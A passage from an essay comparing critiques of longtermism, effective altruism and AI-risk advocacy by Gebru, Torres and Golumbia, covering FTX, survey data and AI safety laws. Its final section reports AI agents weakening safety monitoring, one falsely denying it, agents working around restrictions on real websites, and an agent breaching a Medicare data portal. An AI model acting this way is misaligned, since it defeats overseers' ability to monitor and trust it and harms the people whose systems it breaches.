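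### What they wrote after FTX failed

Gebru and Torres each wrote about FTX within three weeks of its bankruptcy, before the TESCREAL acronym was public. In *What the Sam Bankman-Fried debacle can teach us about "longtermism"*, published in Salon on 20 November, Torres (2022) wrote that critics had long expected something very bad to happen in longtermism's name. Torres distinguished the moderate longtermism in MacAskill's book, which Torres called marketing, from a radical version in the movement's founding papers. Torres considered the radical version dangerous because it combined a utopia of almost unlimited value with the belief that the ends justify the means.

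Torres borrowed an example from Olle Häggström, who is broadly sympathetic to longtermism. The head of the CIA tells the president that somebody in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. Nobody knows who or where he is. Bostrom has estimated that the future could hold 10⁵⁸ digital people, so the expected loss is:

10⁵⁸ × 1/1,000,000 = 10⁵²

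Germany has about 83 million inhabitants, and a president who took the arithmetic literally might destroy the country. Torres knew of no longtermist who was calling for this. A longtermist could object that a nuclear attack would make extinction more likely, but that objection depends on the estimates. Only a principle that forbids mass killing whatever the total would rule the attack out completely.

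Writing almost a year before the trial, Torres suggested that the same reasoning may have persuaded Bankman-Fried that a little fraud was acceptable. Bankman-Fried was a utilitarian, and he had told the *New Yorker* that he was never interested in helping the global poor and that his "all-in commitment" was to longtermism. This is weak evidence of why he took the money. Many financiers have misused customers' deposits without any theory about the far future, and Bankman-Fried's spending on real estate has no obvious longtermist purpose.

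Gebru was more concerned with what effective altruists' money had done to her own field. Her Wired essay, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, appeared on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. She argued that rich donors who wanted to prevent an AI apocalypse had helped start a race to build ever larger language models. Anthropic had raised $704 million the year before, most of it from Bankman-Fried and two other donors she associated with effective altruism, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz. The Future Fund also sponsored an AI safety workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The workshop advertised $100,000 in prizes for the best papers, and Gebru had never seen so much prize money offered in any academic discipline.

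She cited Te Hiku Media as a better model. It built language technology to help revive te reo Māori, the Māori language, and wrote a data licence under which the Māori benefit first from anything taken from them.

The figures show that AI safety researchers had come to rely on a few wealthy people. They are weaker evidence that effective altruism caused the race, because Gebru also counted the money that Musk and Thiel had promised to OpenAI. Both men had spoken at effective altruist conferences, but that does not show that the movement directed their investments. Her argument about dependence would hold even if Bankman-Fried had committed no crime, because legally earned money could have shaped the field in the same way.

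### Where Golumbia agreed and where he differed

Golumbia treated FTX as a failure of unregulated finance, which explains why customers were exposed, while Torres was trying to explain Bankman-Fried's motives. Both could be right, but Golumbia's explanation needs much less evidence because it doesn't depend on what Bankman-Fried was thinking.

Golumbia's 2019 essay connected the hope for a superintelligent machine with white supremacists' reverence for IQ four years before the acronym TESCREAL appeared. He also discussed Yudkowsky, who is prominent in Gebru and Torres's paper. They traced the history back to Galton. One detail in Globaia's timeline supports both accounts. Contributors to the first book on AGI, which Goertzel co-edited in 2007, noted that general intelligence had become an unpopular subject, partly because of the controversy over *The Bell Curve*, Richard Herrnstein and Charles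 Murray's 1994 book on IQ, class and race. The contributors clearly knew about the association, though that does not mean they accepted Murray's views.

Golumbia made his critique first, but that does not show that he influenced Gebru or Torres. Gebru said in the Truthdig conversation that she had come to see the link with eugenics as direct while reading the 2007 book and Goertzel's manifesto. Torres drew on years spent among longtermists. It is unclear whether either used Golumbia's essay, or whether he commented on their acronym in the last months of his life.

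Gebru and Torres mostly ask where an idea came from and who passed it on, while Golumbia asked whose power it increases, and he thought people could serve that power without knowing it. Suppose a researcher who has never read Bostrom becomes afraid of AI after watching her own experiments go wrong. A critique of where ideas came from would not apply to her, but Golumbia's question still would, because her proposals might strengthen a few companies whatever led her to them. The two critiques do overlap, since Gebru and Torres also say that talk of safety centralises power. They also acknowledge that many people who work on AGI hold none of the TESCREAL beliefs.

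Golumbia's targets overlap most with Gebru and Torres's in extropianism. Extropians trust markets over governments, which brings them close to cyberlibertarianism as Golumbia defined it. Musk and Thiel appear in both critiques. But Golumbia also criticized digital-rights campaigners and open-source software advocates, most of whom have no interest in posthumans or the far future. Gebru and Torres include effective altruists who want governments to control AI, a group outside Golumbia's definition.

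Gebru and Torres appeal to researchers to build bounded systems, while Golumbia wanted elected governments to license, regulate or abolish technologies. Golumbia thought ChatGPT should not exist, and Gebru and Torres would probably also object to it because it has no single defined purpose. They might disagree with him about a program that only flags suspicious welfare claims. Its makers could define the task precisely and test the program against past cases, but under Golumbia's theory it would still matter who chose the categories and whether voters could get rid of the program.

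Two later books brought arguments like these to general readers. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), Adam Becker, a science journalist who trained as an astrophysicist, disputes the science behind space colonies and superintelligence and criticises longtermism as part of the same faith in technology. His targets are closer to Gebru and Torres's than to Golumbia's. Gil Durán, a journalist and former political press secretary, is closer to Golumbia in his concern with who governs. His book *The Nerd Reich* (2026) is about technology billionaires' hostility to democracy.

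## Where the critique is disputed, and what the evidence shows

### Golumbia's methods and the TESCREAL label

Patrick Anderson, who wrote the hostile Logos review of *Cyberlibertarianism*, has a personal stake. He had published research on the cypherpunks, and Golumbia cited one of his articles as the work of an "industry of commentators" that was rewriting their history. Even so, Anderson's complaints are specific enough to check. Golumbia spends about forty pages on Edward Snowden, who leaked documents about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency, without citing anything Snowden wrote, even though Snowden had published a memoir. Golumbia also used a 2020 court ruling to argue that the agency's collection of phone records had done no harm, but the article he cited is headlined "Metadata Collection Violated FISA, Ninth Circuit Rules". FISA is the law that governs such surveillance.

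Anderson blames these lapses on the word "inchoate", which he thinks gave Golumbia an excuse not to read his opponents. Galloway, a far more sympathetic reviewer, describes a related habit. When some readers accepted Golumbia's evidence but rejected his conclusion, Golumbia counted their resistance as support for his argument, which makes the argument hard to test.

Anderson does not discuss longtermism, and only part of his objection applies to it. Longtermists have set out their views in books and papers, which Gebru and Torres quote at length. The objection does apply when a critic disregards a stated view, as Torres does in claiming that campaigners against superintelligence do not really oppose it. Such a claim needs documentary evidence, and Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, found a relevant document. In 2002 the transhumanist James Hughes advised his movement to reject its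 "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and embrace government action to make new technologies safe and fairly distributed. This is good evidence that some transhumanists deliberately changed their public message. It does not show that Hughes was insincere about fairness, or that effective altruists later followed his advice.

Golumbia also used "cyberlibertarian" for very different people and organizations, including Facebook, the American Civil Liberties Union and Curtis Yarvin. Galloway thinks many of them are better described as mainstream liberals. Golumbia could still place them on the right by using "liberal" in its older sense, to mean a believer in individual liberty, private property and markets. Galloway found this effective but sometimes had to retrace every step before it convinced him. Broca (2025) opens *Cyber et libertaire*, a critical reading of the book, by asking whether the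 tech world is inherently far-right.

Brennan accepts that the TESCREAL label has a similar use. Yudkowsky wants AI research paused indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks delay will cost lives, yet both assume that human minds are not unique and that AI will help decide the course of the future. Brennan suggests that a medieval peasant would similarly notice how much Republicans and Democrats have in common. But Brennan objects that Torres treats the shared assumptions of a debate as the beliefs of everyone in it. An effective altruist can worry about AI and reject transhumanism. The objection is right about individuals, but it does not undermine the history of the founders and donors.

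Kremers (2026), in *Warum Rainer Mühlhoffs KI-Faschismus-These nicht überzeugt*, raises a similar problem with the word "fascism". He criticises Rainer Mühlhoff, a German professor of AI ethics who sees a new fascism among Silicon Valley's leaders. Mühlhoff does not define fascism but treats three features as sufficient for it: hostility to democracy, readiness for violence and the use of technology as an instrument of power. Kremers replies that the word alarms people because of Mussolini and Hitler, so a critic who stretches it this far cannot assume the same alarm is justified. He adds that merging cyberlibertarianism with neoreaction fails to explain why the tech elite is moving right.

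The last part of Golumbia's book, "Cyberfascism", is open to the same criticism. It connects anarcho-capitalists, who want no state at all, with Yarvin, who wants an absolute ruler to run the state like a company. Rosenberg (2026), in *Reactionary Bricolage*, supports Golumbia in one important case, finding that Yarvin combines anti-democratic theory with a computational understanding of society. But Rosenberg also says this combination is what is new about Yarvin, which suggests that people who thought of society as computation had not generally drawn his conclusions.

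### How effective altruists vote and give

In the 2024 EA Survey, 70 per cent of the 2,078 respondents placed themselves on the left or centre-left. Another 11.9 per cent chose the centre, 7.3 per cent called themselves libertarian and 4.5 per cent leaned right. The libertarian share had fallen since the earliest surveys, which began in 2014. Nobody knows how well the respondents represent the movement, and people with weaker ties to it probably answered less often.

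These figures also mix longtermists with people who care mainly about poverty or animals. Moss and Schmiess analysed an EA Survey and found that support for longtermist causes rises with engagement in the movement, so the average respondent may not think like the people who set longtermist priorities. Still, so few respondents lean right that most committed longtermists are unlikely to be right-wing.

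Bankman-Fried gave to both parties. His public donations went mostly to Democrats, but he told the interviewer Tiffany Fong in November 2022 that he had given Republicans about as much through channels that hid his name. Ryan Salame, another FTX executive, gave more than $20 million to Republican causes and later pleaded guilty to conspiring to make unlawful political contributions. A donor who gives to both parties is probably buying access, and FTX wanted favourable rules for cryptocurrency. But a political committee that Bankman-Fried funded also spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, who ran for Congress in Oregon in 2022 on preventing pandemics and lost the primary. Bankman-Fried was using his wealth to try to choose a legislator, but the candidate he backed wanted the government to do more.

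None of this refutes Golumbia, because he defined the right by who gains power. In a passage LibrarianShipwreck quotes, he wrote that cyberlibertarianism is "not so much about party politics" as about controlling the terms of discussion.

A claim about political function still has to be open to some other test. Its defenders should be able to name a rule that companies escaped, or a decision that passed from a public body to a private one, and show that longtermists helped. The Future Fund fits this description only loosely, because it gave a few people great influence over research but took little away from governments, few of which were paying for work on AI risk in 2022. A binding rule that longtermists supported and the companies resisted would be evidence against the claim. If defenders count such a rule as serving the companies too, no evidence could count against the claim.

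### Donors, institutions and the fraud

Effective altruism is an elite movement by most ordinary measures. In the 2024 survey, 75 per cent of respondents were white, 69 per cent were men, and almost 30 per cent of those who named a university had attended one of the world's top 25. The more serious charge is about the people who funded the institutions.

In the talk *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, Crary (2026), a philosopher at the New School, argues that longtermism came first, contrary to the usual history in which effective altruism began with poverty and later turned to the far future. Yudkowsky used the phrase "effective altruism" in 2007, four years before the movement took the name. Ord was working with Bostrom by 2006 and writing on one of Yudkowsky's blogs by 2009. Gleiberman goes further and calls effective altruism a "Trojan horse" for transhumanism.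 In her account, transhumanists found that they could promote a technology more effectively by warning about its dangers than by praising it.

The dates show that some founders knew the AI circle early, but not that the work on poverty was a cover. Two hedge fund analysts started GiveWell in 2007 because they wanted to know which charities worked. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that global health and poverty dominated the early surveys. Gleiberman could answer that her claim is about leaders and funders, not members. The link between engagement and longtermism fits her account, since newcomers may join to help fund malaria nets and later learn to care about AI. The link would also fit equally well if people who already worry about AI become more involved because the movement offers them jobs. Surveys would have to follow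 the same people over several years to distinguish these explanations.

Crary gives the example of the Future of Life Institute, which received $14 million from Musk and $650 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Such gifts give a few donors enormous influence over which ideas reach the public. But the groups they fund do not always support the donors' industry. In March 2023 the institute published the open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful models. Gleiberman's claim that the movement serves its funders' investments in AI does not explain that letter well.

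Effective altruists reply that they have not abandoned the poor. Brennan points out that Open Philanthropy supports charities for people alive today as well as longtermist projects, and compares this to picking the easy apples from many trees instead of stripping one. Even if the far future matters most, good opportunities to improve it may run out. This answers the charge of neglect, but the same few people still choose the whole portfolio, so the objection about power remains.

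On FTX, Brennan argues that every large movement includes people who do evil things. Effective altruists condemned the fraud, and 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers organisation, had consistently advised against harmful jobs. When Torres blamed longtermist reasoning in 2022, there was little evidence of Bankman-Fried's motives. More emerged at his trial, where Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda, testified that he called himself a utilitarian and thought attempts to justify rules like "don't lie" and "don't steal" on utilitarian grounds did not work.

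He had also discussed risk in public. In a 2022 interview the economist Tyler Cowen offered him an imaginary bet with a 51 per cent chance of doubling the world's value and a 49 per cent chance of destroying it, then asked whether he would keep playing. He was willing to. Each round multiplies the expected value by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, so a strict maximiser never stops. After ten rounds:

Expected value: 1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22

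Chance that anything survives: 0.51¹⁰ ≈ 0.0012

The expected gain is 22 per cent, and the world is almost certainly gone.

Ellison's testimony counts against maximising expected value without any limit or any rule against stealing. Longtermism makes that method more dangerous by adding enormous values to the calculation, but the same reasoning could lead someone to steal to buy malaria nets. A longtermist who accepts firm moral rules would have had to refuse to steal. The testimony therefore makes the doctrine a plausible part of the explanation without showing that it caused the fraud.

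Effective altruist institutions did badly, whatever Bankman-Fried's motives were. *Time* reported in March 2023 that former colleagues had warned the movement's leaders about him years before FTX collapsed. The movement had strong reasons to keep a donor of his size and no independent body to investigate him. The share of surveyed members who named earning to give, the career advice he had followed, as their main career strategy rose from 10.2 per cent in 2022 to 15 per cent in 2024.

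Crary's deepest objection does not depend on donors being dishonest. She argues that effective altruism makes investment the model for all giving, which favours measurable results within the existing system. She adds that people can recognise many injustices only by learning how they came about, and a sum of wellbeing leaves that history out. Her point resembles Golumbia's complaint about what formal systems ignore. An effective altruist can fairly ask what a donor who accepts her objection should fund instead. Crary proposes keeping private money out of politics and journalism and protecting the humanities, but these are political demands more than advice for donors.

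### Who backed the AI laws

n-tv's *Hinter den Gefahren einer Superintelligenz steckt eine totalitäre Ideologie* (2026) reports that AI companies reject state regulation despite their apocalyptic warnings. That is true of much of the industry, but two American laws show a more complicated pattern.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of advanced AI to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. Its sponsors included Encode, a youth-led AI policy group, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic inequality. Anthropic endorsed it. Meta, OpenAI and several trade groups lobbied against it, and OpenAI argued in a letter to the governor that companies meeting federal or European standards should not face separate state rules.

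New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report critical safety incidents. Leading the Future, a political committee, chose the bill's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, as its first target when he ran for Congress. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the law after the governor negotiated changes and signed it.

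AI risk advocates supported both laws, and powerful companies fought them. This counts against extending Golumbia's charge to all AI risk advocacy. Some advocates want much more than these laws. Yudkowsky has called for an international agreement that governments would enforce by bombing illegal data centres if necessary, even at some risk of nuclear war. Crary treats this as proof of extremism. Brennan answers that nuclear powers have weighed such risks since 1945, and that Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research without explaining how to enforce it. Whatever its faults, Yudkowsky's proposal would keep technology within the reach of governments.

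Critics can still argue that the laws suit a few firms. Anthropic already published a safety framework, so SB 53 mostly required Anthropic's competitors to do the same. Under both laws, companies write their own frameworks and governments depend on those companies for information. Neither law gives voters a way to refuse a model. A first violation of the RAISE Act can cost up to $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company the act covers.

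The New York law, however, lacks the usual mechanism of capture. Large firms benefit from regulation when small rivals cannot afford to comply, and the law exempts those rivals by setting a revenue threshold. Capture is a greater danger under licensing, where an expensive approval process could protect companies that already have licences. Golumbia favoured licensing, so this objection applies to his programme as much as to theirs.

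Crary also says that people who fear AI catastrophe often try to block rules on other harms. She quotes a remark that racial justice and related issues are not "as existentially serious" as machines taking over. Someone can rank the problems this way and still support laws against biased software. To show obstruction, critics would need to identify bills on discrimination or labour that AI risk groups opposed.

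### AGI after the advances of 2026

Brennan thinks the real disagreement between Torres and longtermists is about facts. Someone who expects AI to threaten humanity within 30 years will worry about AI, and someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change. Several critics therefore base their argument on the claim that AGI is a fantasy.

In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, Maréchal (September 2026) calls the promise of AGI speculative hype based on cult-like beliefs. She describes AGI as a class of "inorganic, sentient, omniscient and omnipotent beings" and notes that SpaceX used the claim that it was imminent to attract investors in June. In April, Crary made a more technical argument. She doubted that language models would become agents, because an agent can step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. Without some reason to expect models to become agents,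 she said, faith in imminent AGI is "more religious than scientific".

Later evidence counts against both of them. In November 2026, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (November 2026) that its agents completed 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, double the share in March. AGI as researchers usually define it requires broad competence, not omniscience or sentience. Systems that do original mathematics and a growing share of AI research are much closer to that than Maréchal's description suggests, though people still choose most of the tasks.

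The systems also act in ways their makers do not want. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In two cases OpenAI described later that month, agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one agent falsely denied having done so. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Claude had usually worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

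These systems may not be agents in Crary's sense, but a program that gets around a restriction can do damage whether or not it reflects on what it is doing. The incidents caused little harm and do not establish that AI could cause human extinction, but they show that imperfect control of capable AI is a practical problem. People can take that problem seriously without sharing the hope for digital immortality.

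Golumbia's dismissal of the Singularity as crankery now looks much weaker, even though Kurzweil's full forecast has not come true. His charge that the popular idea of AI is incoherent also matters less now that AI systems prove theorems. His doubts about computational minds still stand, because a program's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is not evidence that the program experienced anything. Such a proof therefore does not support Bostrom's figures for future digital lives.

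His political argument also still holds, and the advances make it more urgent. Maréchal complains that public debate treats it as settled that AI will transform society and that people can only adapt. The first claim now has strong support, but no technical result can establish the second, because it concerns what voters may decide. One of OpenAI's incidents shows that voters may not learn enough in time to decide anything. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the Australian government did not hear of it until September.
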